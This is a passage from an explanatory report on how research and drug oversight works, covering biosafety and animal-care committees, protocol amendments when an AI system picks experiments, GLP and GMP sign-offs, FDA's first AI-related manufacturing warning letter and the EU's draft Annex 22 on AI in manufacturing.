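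Biosafety committees exist to ask questions like these. But the three committees were among those that agreed to let a reporter in, and they knew the reporter was watching. At NYU Langone, the reporter had to follow a virtual meeting from a conference room with a communications officer, a biosafety administrator and someone from the legal office.

NIH now requires institutions to post the minutes of institutional biosafety committee (IBC) meetings held on or after June 1, 2025, so outsiders no longer have to request them. The University at Albany's *About the IBC* presents its minutes as part of a commitment to transparency "in accordance with NIH policy", and Stony Brook University lists its meetings from June 24, 2025, alongside a committee roster. Some institutions posted minutes before the rule, including Boston University, which runs a laboratory at the highest containment level and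 was already posting all its IBC minutes in 2022.

The rule makes it much harder for a committee to exist only on paper, because an institution that posts nothing now stands out. It would also allow someone to repeat Hammond's comparison of grants and reviews across the whole country, though nobody appears to have done so yet. The result would depend on how much the minutes contain. NIH has allowed institutions to redact them, and biosafety officers have cited trade secrets, the location of sensitive laboratories, and the safety of researchers, some of whom have received threats. Minutes that record only a project number and a unanimous vote would show that the members met, but not whether they had read the protocol.

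### Would another committee decide the same way?

One test of careful review is whether two committees reach the same conclusion about the same proposal. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* (Varga, 2013) reviewed 19 empirical studies of animal research committees in several countries, including two American experiments that used this test.

In the first study, published in 1989, Rebecca Dresser gave 32 committees four invented protocols that used common procedures. The committees generally agreed that the protocols needed changes to reduce pain and distress. They agreed less on how to assess whether using animals was justified.

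In a 2001 study by Scott Plous and Harold Herzog, fifty US committees each reviewed three real protocols that another committee had already judged. The second committee's decision had no significant relation to the first's.

One possible explanation is that the committees followed different procedures. Some might send a protocol back for a missing detail that others would settle with a phone call, even if their members thought equally well of the research. So Plous and Herzog also compared how individual members had rated the protocols on several points. Members disagreed significantly on every point except how much pain the animals could expect, the only point for which they had detailed criteria. This suggests that the disagreement comes partly from vague standards, and that committees could reduce it by spelling out what members should look for.

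When committees approve nearly every protocol, they will often agree by chance, so the absence of a statistical relation between their decisions is more informative here than a count of how often they match. For example, if two committees each approved 90% of protocols by drawing lots, both would approve 81% and both would refuse 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time without reading any of the protocols.

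Neither experiment tested biosafety committees, and there are reasons to expect both more and less agreement among them. The risk groups give members a shared starting point, much like the pain criteria in the 2001 study. But assessing the risk of a new construct requires judgment, and the members at New York Medical College initially disagreed even about a familiar type of virus.

For ethics boards, the evidence here is more anecdotal. In *From anonymity to “open doors”*, an interview study, IRB members and staff thought that institutions differed in whether they required ethics training for everyone involved in research, and in how much. *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research on human exposure* describes a dispute at Brown University over a study of environmental toxins. The university's IRB refused to accept the NIH training certificates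 that staff at two partner organizations had earned, and made them take another online course, which did not cover the ethical problems particular to research with community groups. A board can evidently be strict about things that have little to do with a study's risks.

### What a high approval rate means

Committees approve the great majority of the proposals they review. Critics of animal committees have taken this as a sign that the committees do not work. Others reply, as Varga notes, that there is no standard for what proportion of proposals a committee should reject.

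The final vote is a poor measure of a review's effect because much of the correction happens earlier. At Johns Hopkins Medicine's Institutional Biosafety Committee, a subgroup checks protocols for missing information a week before the full committee votes. Safety staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center look at applications before the committee does. Investigators also learn what their committee will accept and write their protocols accordingly. A committee will approve almost everything if all of this works well, but also if nobody reads the protocols.

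The number of required changes is a somewhat better guide to how closely committees examine applications. Jann Hau and colleagues went through the minutes of Swedish animal ethics committees from 1989 to 2000. The committees approved most applications, but 18.1% only after modifications. Most of the changes were refinements, meaning ways to cause the animals less pain or distress. Several of the modified applications were renewals of previously approved projects, so a second review could still lead to improvements.

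Even so, a committee that requests changes can miss important issues. In another Swedish study that Varga reviewed, committees often approved applications to use genetically modified animals even though the applications gave too little information on ethically relevant points. Researchers who observed Canadian committees found that most of the members' comments were technical, although some of these affected how the animals would be treated. In interviews and surveys, members tend to rate their own work favorably. In one American survey, 98% of respondents believed that their committee advanced animal welfare, but the veterinarians often answered individual questions differently from other members.

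None of these studies measured whether the animals suffered less because a committee had reviewed the work. Varga concluded in 2013 that researchers knew "almost nothing" about how well the committees protected animals. The equivalent measure for biosafety would be accidents prevented, which is even harder to observe because serious accidents are rare and institutions may not report minor ones.

### Who sits on the committee, and who pays for it

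Conflict-of-interest rules usually apply to individual members. Tulane University bars IBC members from reviewing projects they are, have been or expect to be involved in. At UMass Dartmouth, a single reviewer may approve minor amendments and some low-hazard work outside the NIH guidelines, but must first confirm that they have no conflict of interest and enough expertise.

These rules do not address the institution's own interest in the grant, the publication and the patent. Most committee members work for the institution, and some may one day need a favorable decision from the colleague whose protocol they are reviewing. Varga's review of studies of animal committees included interviews with 28 members at four Canadian universities, which pointed to a bias towards institutional or scientific interests. A study of leading American institutions found that animal researchers made up most of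 the membership and argued that this favored approval. One of its three authors worked for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, which opposes animal experiments. The membership figures may well be right, but the study did not show that committees with fewer researchers decide differently.

The two unaffiliated members of an IBC are supposed to bring an outside view, but Undark found that they are often scientists or biosafety experts. GAO's *Role of Biosafety Committees*, a report by the auditing office of Congress, drew on a May 1987 survey of committee chairs and found that most unaffiliated members already had backgrounds related to genetic engineering. Stony Brook's roster lists one under biochemistry and molecular biology and the other under plant biology. Such members may be less independent of the profession, but they can follow the discussion. The community member who raised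 the problem of the two coronaviruses at Columbia had expertise in clinical research, and someone without it might not have thought to ask.

Expertise also matters because the committee has to be able to tell when the investigator, who wants to do the experiment, has misjudged its risk or the containment it needs. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* explains that under the NIH guidelines, the investigator makes the initial risk assessment and proposes the containment level.

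Commercial committees also raise the question of independence. Many clinics that test gene therapies have no IBC of their own, so companies set up and run one for them. By early 2022, three companies together maintained more than 1,000 IBCs. One of them, Clinical Biosafety Services, had opened in 2017 with a single client and by then ran more than 500. Its founder told Undark that clients paid around $6,000 a year and that committee members received about $150 per meeting. At Advarra, another of the three, a core group of experts sat on hundreds of committees, joined by local community members the company could call on at short notice. Advarra aimed to finish a review within six business days.

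A company known for refusing protocols could lose customers. Advarra's head of biosafety, Daniel Eisenman, responded to this concern by saying that committee members' pay does not depend on their decisions, and that rubber-stamping would damage the company's reputation and the value of its reviews. The pay arrangement addresses the members' incentives but not the company's. A university also has a conflict of interest, since it wants its own research to go ahead, but its scientists cannot take a rejected protocol to a competing committee, whereas a clinic or trial sponsor can change providers.

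A specialist at a commercial company who reviews the same kind of gene therapy at hundreds of sites will know it better than a local committee that sees one a year, and will probably judge it more consistently. But if that specialist overlooks a hazard, hundreds of sites may share the mistake. David Gillum, a former president of ABSA International and the lead author of the 2024 survey, doubted that commercially run committees truly represent the institution and the community, though he believed they met NIH's requirements. Companies had approached him to serve as a community member, despite his prominence in the field.

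Boston also requires an independent committee, convened by the city's public health commission, to approve all research there at biosafety levels 3 and 4. The committee answers to neither the research institution nor a paying client. The city council also has 30 days to raise concerns about the highest-risk work, but it had not used this power by 2022. Kate Mellouk, who oversaw research compliance at Boston University, said that the local rules could slow research and did not necessarily make anyone safer. An official at the commission replied that its frequent laboratory inspections gave residents an assurance "that federal oversight alone cannot provide".

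## What does the approval of an animal protocol authorise?

When an institutional animal care and use committee (IACUC) approves a protocol, it allows a laboratory to carry out certain procedures on an approximate number of animals for up to three years. The researchers then choose the individual experiments, or let an AI system choose them. No committee member has to review an experiment that fits the approved description.

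### What a protocol must contain

The Animal Welfare Act regulation in the eCFR requires a proposal to include:

- the species and the approximate number of animals
- the reasons for using animals at all, and for choosing that species and that number
- a complete description of what the researchers will do to the animals
- the steps they will take to limit pain and discomfort, including the drugs they will use
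- the method of euthanasia, if they will kill the animals

NIH's *Public Health Service Policy on Humane Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* (2015) requires nearly the same information in applications for federal health research money.

The regulation sets a threshold at "more than momentary or slight pain or distress", but neither it nor the Policy grades pain on a scale. If a procedure may cross that threshold, the investigator must consult a veterinarian while planning the work, and must use sedatives, painkillers or anesthetics unless they give a written scientific justification for withholding them. The investigator must also describe in writing how they searched for alternatives. The Policy has the same rule on painkillers, but its approval criteria don't require a written description of the search. Under the government principles printed with the Policy, researchers should consider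 methods such as computer simulation.

Under both sets of rules, researchers must painlessly kill any animal that would otherwise suffer severe or chronic pain that they cannot relieve, either at the end of the procedure or, if appropriate, during it. Protocols usually put this into practice through humane endpoints, which are signs, such as a certain loss of weight, at which the researcher must stop and treat or kill the animal.

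The rules don't specify how detailed a "complete description" has to be. A protocol might say that mice will receive a named compound at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or that they will receive any of a family of compounds at 1 to 50 milligrams per kilogram. Institutions often encourage the broader description. UCLA's *significant changes* policy advises researchers to build in flexibility, for instance by listing a range of drug doses, a maximum volume of blood and alternative ways of collecting it. NIH's *EXAMPLE IC ACUC Policy* (2021), a template for the agency's own laboratories, also recommends parameter ranges to avoid unnecessary changes after approval.

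After three years, the committee needs a new written description of the work. Until then, it inspects the animal facilities every six months. If researchers depart from their description, the committee can suspend the work, but only by a majority vote at a meeting with a quorum.

### Changing an approved protocol

The approval a change needs depends on what the researchers want to change. NIH's *Guidance on Significant Changes to Animal Activities* (2014), which the Department of Agriculture agrees with, sorts changes as follows.

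| Change | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Survival surgery instead of surgery from which the animal never wakes; more pain, distress or invasiveness; a new species, study objective or lead researcher; a location outside the committee's oversight; anything that affects staff safety | The full committee or a designated member |
| Anesthetics, painkillers, sedatives or experimental substances; a switch to another accepted method of euthanasia; the duration, frequency, type or number of procedures | Staff, after a veterinarian has verified that the change fits a policy the committee has approved |
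| More animals | Staff, within limits the committee has set |
| Other personnel, contact details, typing errors | Staff, without needing a policy |
| Fewer animals | Nobody |

Institutions don't have to use the lighter routes. Without a suitable policy, the changes in the second and third rows go to the committee or a designated member.

NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Flexibilities for Streamlining IACUC Review of Protocols* (2023) explains that a veterinarian cannot use verification to add a procedure that is not already in the protocol. The committee must also have approved a reference, such as a handbook of drug doses, that sets the permitted values. Staff may approve more animals only if the study's objectives and its reasons for using animals stay the same.

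The 2014 guidance is still current. NIH's *Protocol Review Resources*, a web page last updated on October 21, 2026, quotes it as the way committees handle changes. In 2023 NIH asked for comments on ways to speed up the process further, such as giving committee members three business days instead of seven to call for a full meeting, and letting a change verified by a veterinarian take effect immediately without notifying the committee. NIH does not appear to have issued a final version. The University of California's *NIH Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare (OLAW) Notices*, a list kept for its campuses, explains that such notices are recommendations unless they cite a legal requirement. However, the regulation and the Policy require approval for significant changes, and NIH treats making one without prior approval as an incident that must be reported.

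Because institutions write their own policies within this guidance, the same change can receive different scrutiny. The University of Illinois' *IACUC Protocol Amendment Review* lets a veterinarian on the committee and the chair, or the chair's designee, approve a different test compound if it does not change the study's objectives or increase pain, invasiveness, toxicity risk or the biosafety level. They can also approve new experiments that use the same procedures in the same way. Washington University in St. Louis' *Review Processes for Protocol Amendments* (2017) lets a veterinarian verify a new dose or route for an approved substance, but sends any new experimental substance to a designated member or the full committee. The Forsyth Institute's *Veterinary Verification of Significant Changes* (2015) gives its consulting veterinarian authority over injection sites, dosages and compounds.

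### A different compound every day

Suppose a university laboratory with NIH funding is looking for a compound that lowers blood sugar in diabetic mice. Each working day, an AI system uses the results so far to pick a compound and a dose for eight new mice. The committee has approved a protocol for 600 mice of one strain. Under it, the researchers may give the mice any compound from a family that blocks a particular enzyme, by mouth, at 1 to 50 milligrams per kilogram, once a day for up to five days. They may take small blood samples, and they must kill any mouse that loses a fifth of its weight.

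The laboratory can follow the AI system's choice without asking anyone if the system picks:

- another compound from the family
- a different dose within the range
- two days of treatment instead of five
- a repeat of an earlier test
- six mice instead of eight

It needs an amendment for each of these:

- **A dose of 80 milligrams per kilogram.** A veterinarian may be able to verify it, if a policy covers the compound and the dose.
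- **Injection instead of dosing by mouth.** Illinois and Washington University let a veterinarian deal with some changes of route. But if the protocol contains no injections, a committee could reasonably regard this as a new procedure, which a designated member or the full committee must approve.
- **A pump implanted under the skin.** The mouse has to survive surgery, so this also needs a designated member or the full committee.
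- **A 601st mouse.** Staff may be able to approve it.
- **A compound likely to cause seizures.** A designated member or the full committee must approve it if the protocol did not anticipate that much distress.
- **A switch to looking for weight-loss drugs.** The animals might experience nothing new, but the study's objective has changed, so a designated member or the full committee must approve it.

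The number of animals is probably the first limit this laboratory would reach. At eight mice per working day, it would use its 600 in 15 weeks, although the approval can last three years. UCLA's policy would let the committee's chair or vice-chair add up to 300 more, enough for about another seven weeks. Illinois uses its quick route only for changes of less than 10%, which would add enough mice for about a week. To run the system for three years, at 250 working days a year, the laboratory would have to request 6,000 mice at the start and justify that number before the AI system had chosen any experiments.

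The dose range gives the committee less control than it seems to. A maximum dose limits harm fairly well for a familiar drug, because people know what the drug does at that dose, but it may not for newly designed compounds. Ten milligrams of one might do nothing, while the same amount of a close relative could kill the mouse. The humane endpoint limits how long an animal suffers after it shows signs of harm, but it cannot prevent the harm.

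New compounds also make veterinary verification harder. A published handbook will not list a newly designed molecule, so the committee would need another reference to set the permitted values. Illinois's condition that a new compound carry no greater risk of toxicity is similarly hard to check if nobody has ever given the compound to an animal. The reviewers might have to rely on chemical similarity, tests in cells or a computer prediction, possibly from the system that proposed the compound.

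If the protocol had named one compound, the laboratory would need a person's approval each time the AI system picked another. At Washington University, at least a designated committee member would have to give that approval. If the committee accepts the whole family of compounds, it makes one decision for about 75 experiments. Its members then have to judge the worst combination of compound, dose and duration that the wording permits, because they may never see the ones the system picks.

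Somebody in the laboratory still has to check that each proposal stays within the protocol. Software can compare the dose, the route and the running total of mice with the approved limits. It is harder to automate judgments about whether the mice are suffering more than the protocol described, or whether the system has drifted towards a different objective. The federal rules require researchers to stay within the approval, but don't require a committee member to check this every day.

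### Project licences in the EU and the UK

In the European Union, an animal research project needs authorization from a competent authority, the body that a member state designates to evaluate such projects. *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) requires that authority to evaluate the project's objectives and predicted scientific benefits. The authority must also carry out a harm-benefit analysis, which assesses whether the expected outcome justifies the animals' suffering, taking ethical considerations into account.

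The American regulation contains no such test. It requires an IACUC to make sure that researchers avoid or minimize pain, but not to decide whether the remaining pain is worth the knowledge gained. The nearest equivalent is in the principles printed with the Public Health Service Policy, which say that researchers should design procedures with "due consideration" of their relevance to health, knowledge or the good of society. An American committee can therefore concentrate on how the laboratory will treat the mice, without having to decide, as a European authority must, whether the search for a blood-sugar drug justifies using them.

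An EU authorization lasts at most five years. The authority must decide within 40 working days (eight weeks) of receiving a complete and correct application, and may extend this once, by up to 15 working days (three weeks), for a complex or multidisciplinary project. The American regulation sets no deadline for the committee's decision.

The directive requires an amendment for any change that may have a negative impact on animal welfare, and the amendment needs another favorable evaluation. Switching to a compound expected to be no more harmful would not trigger this rule, although the laboratory must still keep to what its authorization describes. Member states may also allow one authorization to cover several generic projects, but only for work that regulators require, or for production or diagnosis with established methods, so a laboratory searching for new drugs would not normally qualify.

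Some projects also undergo a retrospective assessment, in which the authority examines whether the project achieved its objectives and how much harm it did. The assessment is mandatory for projects that use non-human primates or involve procedures classed as severe. The committee does not have to determine whether the research achieved anything in the American three-year review.

The United Kingdom was an EU member bound by the directive's maximum periods when it amended its law through *The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 Amendment Regulations 2012* (2012). The amended *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* (1986) contains a harm-benefit test in almost the same words as the directive. In Great Britain, a local animal welfare and ethical review body reviews the application first. The Home Office's Animals in Science Regulation Unit then evaluates it and grants the project licence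 on behalf of the Secretary of State.

A British licence contains protocols, each a set of procedures with a severity category. According to the Animals in Science Regulation Unit's *Advice Note*, the category is non-recovery, mild, moderate or severe, depending on how much an individual animal is likely to suffer. In Northern Ireland, every project licence carries a condition meant to keep researchers within the licence's severity limits, according to the Department of Health's *Standard Condition 18 Advice Note* (2026). If one of the AI system's compounds made the mice suffer more than their protocol allowed, the laboratory would have crossed a severity limit, even at a dose within the approved range. A severity limit suits untested compounds better than a dose range does, though the laboratory may only discover a breach by watching the animals.

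### How broad should an approval be?

Supporters of broad protocols think that without them, committees spend much of their time on changes that don't affect the animals. PRIM&R's *Smart New Guidance Gives Institutions the Opportunity to Be More Efficient*, a post on the blog of an association for research-ethics professionals, welcomed the 2014 guidance because researchers would no longer have to resubmit certain changes from scratch. NIH maintains that the quicker ways of approving changes preserve animal welfare if institutions use them correctly. Flexibility can even help the animals, because a researcher who must wait for permission to try a gentler technique may keep using the old one.

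The case against broad protocols is that nobody can properly judge an experiment before it is described. This problem is more serious where the law requires a harm-benefit test, because an authority can weigh the likely benefit of a particular experiment, but for hundreds of unspecified ones it can only weigh the benefit of the program as a whole. A valuable program may then include experiments that would not have justified their use of animals if considered separately. A scientist who has to plan each experiment may drop the weak ones to save effort, but an AI system can propose more with little effort.

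A British review, *Rethinking the project licence application and assessment process to maximise 3Rs impacts* (2026), found that the details applicants must give are sometimes so general that they mean little, and sometimes so precise that they go out of date during the research. NC3Rs, the national center for replacing, reducing and refining the use of animals in research, carried out the review at the request of the Home Office. It analyzed the application form and consulted 25 people from across the field, including researchers, reviewers, regulators and the animal charity RSPCA. The review also found that some licences run to several hundred pages, and that applicants often write at length about the general benefits of their work without identifying the gap in knowledge they want to fill.

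NC3Rs recommends that licences describe the effects on the animals and leave out much of the technical detail. It also wants applicants to explain the purpose of the work and the choice of animal model more precisely in a published overview. It estimates that these changes would shorten a typical application by about a quarter, from 60 pages to 45 in its example.

This seems a better approach than making protocols broader or narrower. Reviewers learn little from the exact dose of an untested compound, but researchers can act on a clear limit on suffering. Such a limit also relies on a judgment about expected pain, the one point on which committee members in Plous and Herzog's experiment did not disagree significantly. But it does not help anyone decide whether a particular experiment is worth doing.

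NC3Rs recommends study plans for individual experiments. Some institutions already use these plans to manage each study and check that it complies with the licence. Under this recommendation, the Home Office would set the minimum information a plan must contain. The laboratory with the AI system might need a new plan every day, which software could easily write. Experiments would again be judged case by case only if a person read each plan before the mice received the compound and had the authority to refuse it.

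## What must a person sign under good laboratory and good manufacturing practice?

Good laboratory practice (GLP) requires a named scientist to sign a written plan for each study, which is more than American law requires for most animal experiments. But GLP applies only to safety studies meant for a regulator, so it covers very few of the experiments an AI system would propose while searching for a drug. Good manufacturing practice (GMP) applies later still, once somebody makes a drug for people to take.

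### Where GLP begins

FDA's GLP rules (21 CFR Part 58) cover studies supporting applications for food additives, medical devices and veterinary drugs as well as human medicines. Their definition of a covered study (GovInfo, 2023) includes experiments "in vivo or in vitro" that test a substance prospectively to determine its safety, so tests in cells can count as well as tests in animals. It excludes basic exploratory studies, trials in people, field trials in animals, and studies of a substance's physical or chemical characteristics.

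An AI system that looks for a stronger enzyme blocker, or one that dissolves better, is therefore proposing experiments outside GLP. Toxicity tests are less clear-cut because they concern safety. Many drug companies check early whether their compounds block hERG, a channel in heart cells, since drugs that block it can cause dangerous heart rhythms. A laboratory testing 200 compounds this way to decide which to drop would normally work outside GLP, because it is not collecting evidence for FDA. It would usually repeat the test under GLP on the one compound it wanted to give to people.

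FDA wrote the good laboratory practice (GLP) rules because laboratories had given it false data. In the mid-1970s, its inspectors found serious discrepancies in animal studies by the drug company G.D. Searle. The records of one study listed a rat as alive in week 88, dead from week 92 to week 104, alive in week 108 and dead in week 112. Inspectors found worse problems at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the country's largest contract testing companies, where staff had invented results and replaced dead animals with new ones without recording it. FDA proposed the GLP rules in November 1976 and issued them in December 1978. In 1983, a jury convicted three of Industrial Bio-Test's former managers of fraud.

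FDA cannot repeat a two-year rat study for every application, and an invented table of results looks much like a real one, so it needs some way to trace a reported number back to an animal. The need is weaker in discovery, where a company that misjudges a compound's potency mostly wastes its own money, and later experiments will probably expose the mistake. A company that conceals a tumor, by contrast, can harm patients. An AI system makes a bad discovery result somewhat more damaging, because the system may learn from it and choose the next hundred experiments badly, but most of the damage is still to the company.

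### Who signs a GLP study

For the rat study that the start-up commissioned for its anti-inflammatory protein, the study director must sign and date a protocol that states the study's purpose and design, the methods for controlling bias, the number and strain of rats, every dose, the measurements and the statistical methods. The sponsor must also approve the protocol.

Once dosing starts, whoever writes down an observation must date it and sign or initial it. If an instrument collects the data automatically, the record must identify the person responsible for the input. Anyone who corrects an entry has to leave the original legible and give a reason. The quality assurance unit inspects the study at intervals and immediately reports serious problems to the study director and management.

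At the end of a study, the pathologist and other specialists sign reports on their parts of the work, and the study director signs the final report. The quality assurance unit compares that report with the raw data, then adds a signed statement giving the dates of its inspections. If someone later finds an error, the study director must sign an amendment that explains the correction.

The study director must also sign any change of plan during the study. If an AI system recommends a higher top dose on the tenth day and the laboratory adopts it, the study director must document the change and the reason for it, sign and date the document, and keep it with the protocol. A GLP study that changed its dose every day would therefore need a signed change every day, whereas under the mouse protocol described earlier, the laboratory could test about 75 compounds in succession without a new signature.

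The study director could avoid this by putting the rule for choosing doses into the protocol. Toxicologists already do so in the up-and-down procedure, a standard test of how much of a substance kills a rat. They dose one animal at a time. If it survives, the next animal gets a higher dose, and if it dies, a lower one. The US Environmental Protection Agency distributes software that calculates each dose and indicates when to stop. So under GLP, software can choose the next step in an experiment if the study director has approved the method of choosing in advance. A short formula is easy to approve, but with a large AI model whose choices nobody can predict, the study director would be signing for much more than they could check.

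None of these people has to decide whether the study is worth doing. The quality assurance unit checks that the laboratory followed the protocol and reported what it recorded. GLP makes it harder to falsify results and easier to catch anyone who does, but a study with too few animals, or with a strain of rat insensitive to the chemical, can still pass every inspection. In the long dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, academic scientists accused regulators of preferring badly designed industry studies because those studies complied with GLP.

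### The OECD principles

Most other countries with large drug industries follow the GLP principles that the OECD, an organization of mainly wealthy countries, adopted in 1981 and revised in 1997. These principles are close to FDA's rules and similar in scope. They apply to safety studies that regulations require for registering or licensing a product, but not to discovery work.

Under the OECD principles of good laboratory practice, quality assurance staff verify that the study plan complies with the principles, and the study director signs the final report to accept responsibility for the validity of the data. When several sites share a study, a principal investigator can supervise the work at one of them for the study director, who keeps overall responsibility. The study director approves intended changes to the study plan, called amendments, with a dated signature, and must acknowledge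 and explain unplanned departures from it, called deviations.

The principles also have a commercial purpose. OECD member countries have agreed to accept each other's safety data if the laboratory followed OECD test guidelines and GLP. A rat study done in Germany can then satisfy regulators in several countries, which saves money and animals. A company that dropped the signatures to save time would lose this benefit and might have to repeat the study.

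European regulators have not yet decided whether to write guidance on AI for non-clinical work. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of a data group it runs with national regulators, this guidance was still "under discussion", while documents on clinical trials, drug safety monitoring and manufacturing were already under way.

### Releasing a batch

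A GMP sign-off applies to a batch, the quantity of a drug made in one run. If a company intends a batch for patients or volunteers, someone must decide whether it is fit to use. An AI system can vary the temperature and nutrients in development runs without anyone releasing the batches, because nobody will take the product.

In American commercial production, the quality control unit makes this decision after reviewing the production records. If the batch failed a test, or the yield was unexpectedly high or low, the company must investigate. The unit also approves or rejects the procedures and specifications that affect the drug's quality. One person must prepare and sign the master production record, which is the recipe for every batch, and a second person must independently check and sign it. For some steps, such as weighing ingredients, automated equipment may replace one of the two people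 who would otherwise do and check the work, but one person must still verify that the equipment did it properly.

Like some of the biosafety committees that Hammond investigated, a quality unit can exist without doing its job, or be missing entirely. *FDA warns drugmakers in India, China and the US for GMP issues*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, describes two examples from 2026. FDA told one company that its quality unit was "not able to fully exercise its authority". It faulted another, Safrel Pharmaceuticals in New Jersey, for having no quality control unit in any part of its manufacturing. Until an inspector notices, such a company can ship batches that no one has properly reviewed.

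FDA exempted most first-in-human material from the detailed regulation because many of the requirements suit large, repeated commercial batches and make little sense for a small batch that may never be made again. The exemption ends once the sponsor has the drug available for one of the larger phase 2 or phase 3 trials that follow, or once the drug is lawfully on the market. Any later phase 1 trial of the same drug must use material made under the full rules.

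In the European Union, an individual called the qualified person makes the decision and certifies in a register that each batch meets the law and the terms of the drug's license. A drug manufacturer must have at least one qualified person, normally someone with a degree in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry or a related science and at least two years of practical experience. National authorities can suspend a qualified person during disciplinary proceedings. Batches for clinical trials, including first-in-human trials, generally need this certification too, so the EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for phase 1.

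An American company can divide the work of releasing a batch among the staff of its quality unit. A qualified person can also rely on other people's tests and records, but must personally certify the batch. Personal certification makes it harder for a company to treat an AI system's recommendation as the decision, because one professional's position depends on the decision. It could also encourage caution that doesn't help patients, since that professional may suffer for releasing a bad batch and gains little from releasing a good one early.

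The role of qualified person will apparently survive the reform of EU medicines law. *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines, reports that the new directive and regulation enter into force on December 23, 2026, and that most provisions apply from December 2028. According to *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*, an article on a GMP news site, the legislation does not explicitly address GMP. It moves the conditions for becoming a qualified person to an annex, but according to the article this is not expected to bring companies "a real relief".

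### FDA's first warning about AI in drug manufacturing

In October 2025, the FDA inspected a small manufacturer of homeopathic products in Michigan. The company told inspectors that it had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. It had also sold drugs without process validation, the work that shows a manufacturing process reliably gives the intended product. The company said it had not known the law required this, because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

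FDA responded with a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), dated April 2, which treats the failure to review the AI-written documents as a violation of the quality unit's duty to approve procedures and specifications. If the company resumes production and uses AI for GMP work, "an authorized human representative" of the quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation. *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, calls this the first time FDA has cited a drug manufacturer for relying improperly on AI to meet its GMP duties. Earlier warning letters about AI dealt with whether a system was itself a medical device, according to *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) by Morgan Lewis, another law firm.

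The case does not show how FDA would treat a competent company. Inspectors found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes, so it would have broken the law even if a person had written every document. The legal point is also ordinary, because a quality unit must approve a procedure whether an employee, a consultant or a computer drafted it.

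The demand that a human clear "any output" is more striking, especially since the regulation on the quality unit does not use the word "human". FDA probably did not mean that a person must approve every adjustment by an AI system that changes a reactor's settings each minute, although a literal reading would require it. FDA's examples are developing procedures and specifications. A warning letter also applies to one company's violations and does not create a new rule for the industry.

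FDA has been developing a more general approach. IFPMA (2026), the international federation of drug manufacturers, notes that FDA's advanced manufacturing program has made AI a priority. The federation also lists FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on using AI to support regulatory decisions. The draft covers AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety or quality, including in manufacturing, but not those used in drug discovery. FDA made roughly the same distinction for laboratory records in 1978.

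### The EU's draft Annex 22

The EU has gone further and drafted GMP rules specifically for AI. The European Commission and PIC/S, a cooperation scheme among national inspectorates, released the draft, *Annex 22*, for consultation in July 2025. It would govern AI models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The draft allows only static, deterministic models. A static model does not keep learning during use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input.

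A factory could use an image classifier with fixed parameters to reject vials that contain particles, but it should not use a model that continues to learn from each day's vials. This restriction would also prevent an AI system that revises its next proposal after every result, the kind most useful for experiments, from controlling a critical step in production.

The draft also keeps generative AI and large language models out of critical uses, and presents this as a consequence of the two conditions. This does not quite follow, because an engineer can freeze a language model and remove the randomness from how it picks words, so that it gives very nearly the same answer every time. Repeatability also does not make an answer correct, since a deterministic classifier can repeatedly misjudge the same kind of vial. A better reason for caution is that a language model accepts almost any text as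 input, and a company cannot easily test it across everything staff might type.

In noncritical work, the draft allows generative AI if qualified staff are responsible for checking that its output suits the purpose. For critical uses it requires people to do several things before a permitted model goes into operation:

- An expert in the process takes responsibility for describing exactly what the model is for and what data it will receive.
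- The same kind of expert sets the standard the model must meet, which has to be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces.
- Staff who have seen the test data stay out of training the model, or work in a pair with a colleague who has not seen it.
- Someone reviews which features of the data led to the model's decisions before the company approves the test results.

The draft does not require a person to check every decision a model makes. If a company has tested a model less thoroughly and relies on an operator to make the final decision, it must monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. It must also keep records, and the operator may have to review every output. More testing can therefore reduce the need for human review. A company could remove people from routine inspection by showing that the model performs at least as well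 as they did, so it would first have to measure their performance.

Checking each AI output may not be enough. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a European drug company whose AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing problems. The quality team approved each rating, but a periodic review found that the tool had never rated a problem at one site as high risk, although some should have been. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, whereas this site did packaging. When the site's reports lacked words such as "sterile", the tool gave them a low or medium rating.

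Every rating had seemed plausible to the person who approved it, and the error appeared only when someone compared several months of them. This is a consultant's account of one unnamed client, so it cannot show how common the problem is. But the mechanism is easy to believe, and it would apply equally to a scientist who approved an AI system's experiments one at a time. Each proposal might be reasonable even if the system steadily ignored one class of compounds. The draft requires monitoring whether incoming data still resemble the data a model was meant for. That could have caught the problem with the packaging site, but another signature on each rating probably would not have.

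Annex 22 is not yet in force and may change considerably. The consultation closed in October 2025 with about 1,300 comments. In February 2026 EMA still expected a final text by the end of the year, but the minutes of the June meeting put publication in early 2027. It was still a consultation draft on November 4, according to Bhandari's article. FDA also has some influence on the text, since two of its staff sit on the drafting group, according to a conference report by ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers.

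The ban on generative AI in critical uses is the part most likely to change. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the program for a workshop on June 30 and July 1, 2026, says the comments suggested support for potentially allowing such uses. EMA invited experts to propose guardrails, meaning technical limits that prevent or catch a model's errors, and asked how much human oversight a company would still need with them in place. It also asked whether, for some critical decisions, "no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient".

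## What permission does an AI-discovered drug need before its first human trial?

An AI-designed drug needs the same two permissions as any other drug before a volunteer in the United States can take it. The first is an investigational new drug application (IND) in effect at FDA, which can take effect automatically if the agency doesn't respond within thirty days. The second is explicit approval from an ethics board (IRB).

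### What an IND contains

According to the eCFR, the sponsor must submit:

- a plan for the coming year, with the rationale for the drug and the number of patients it expects to treat
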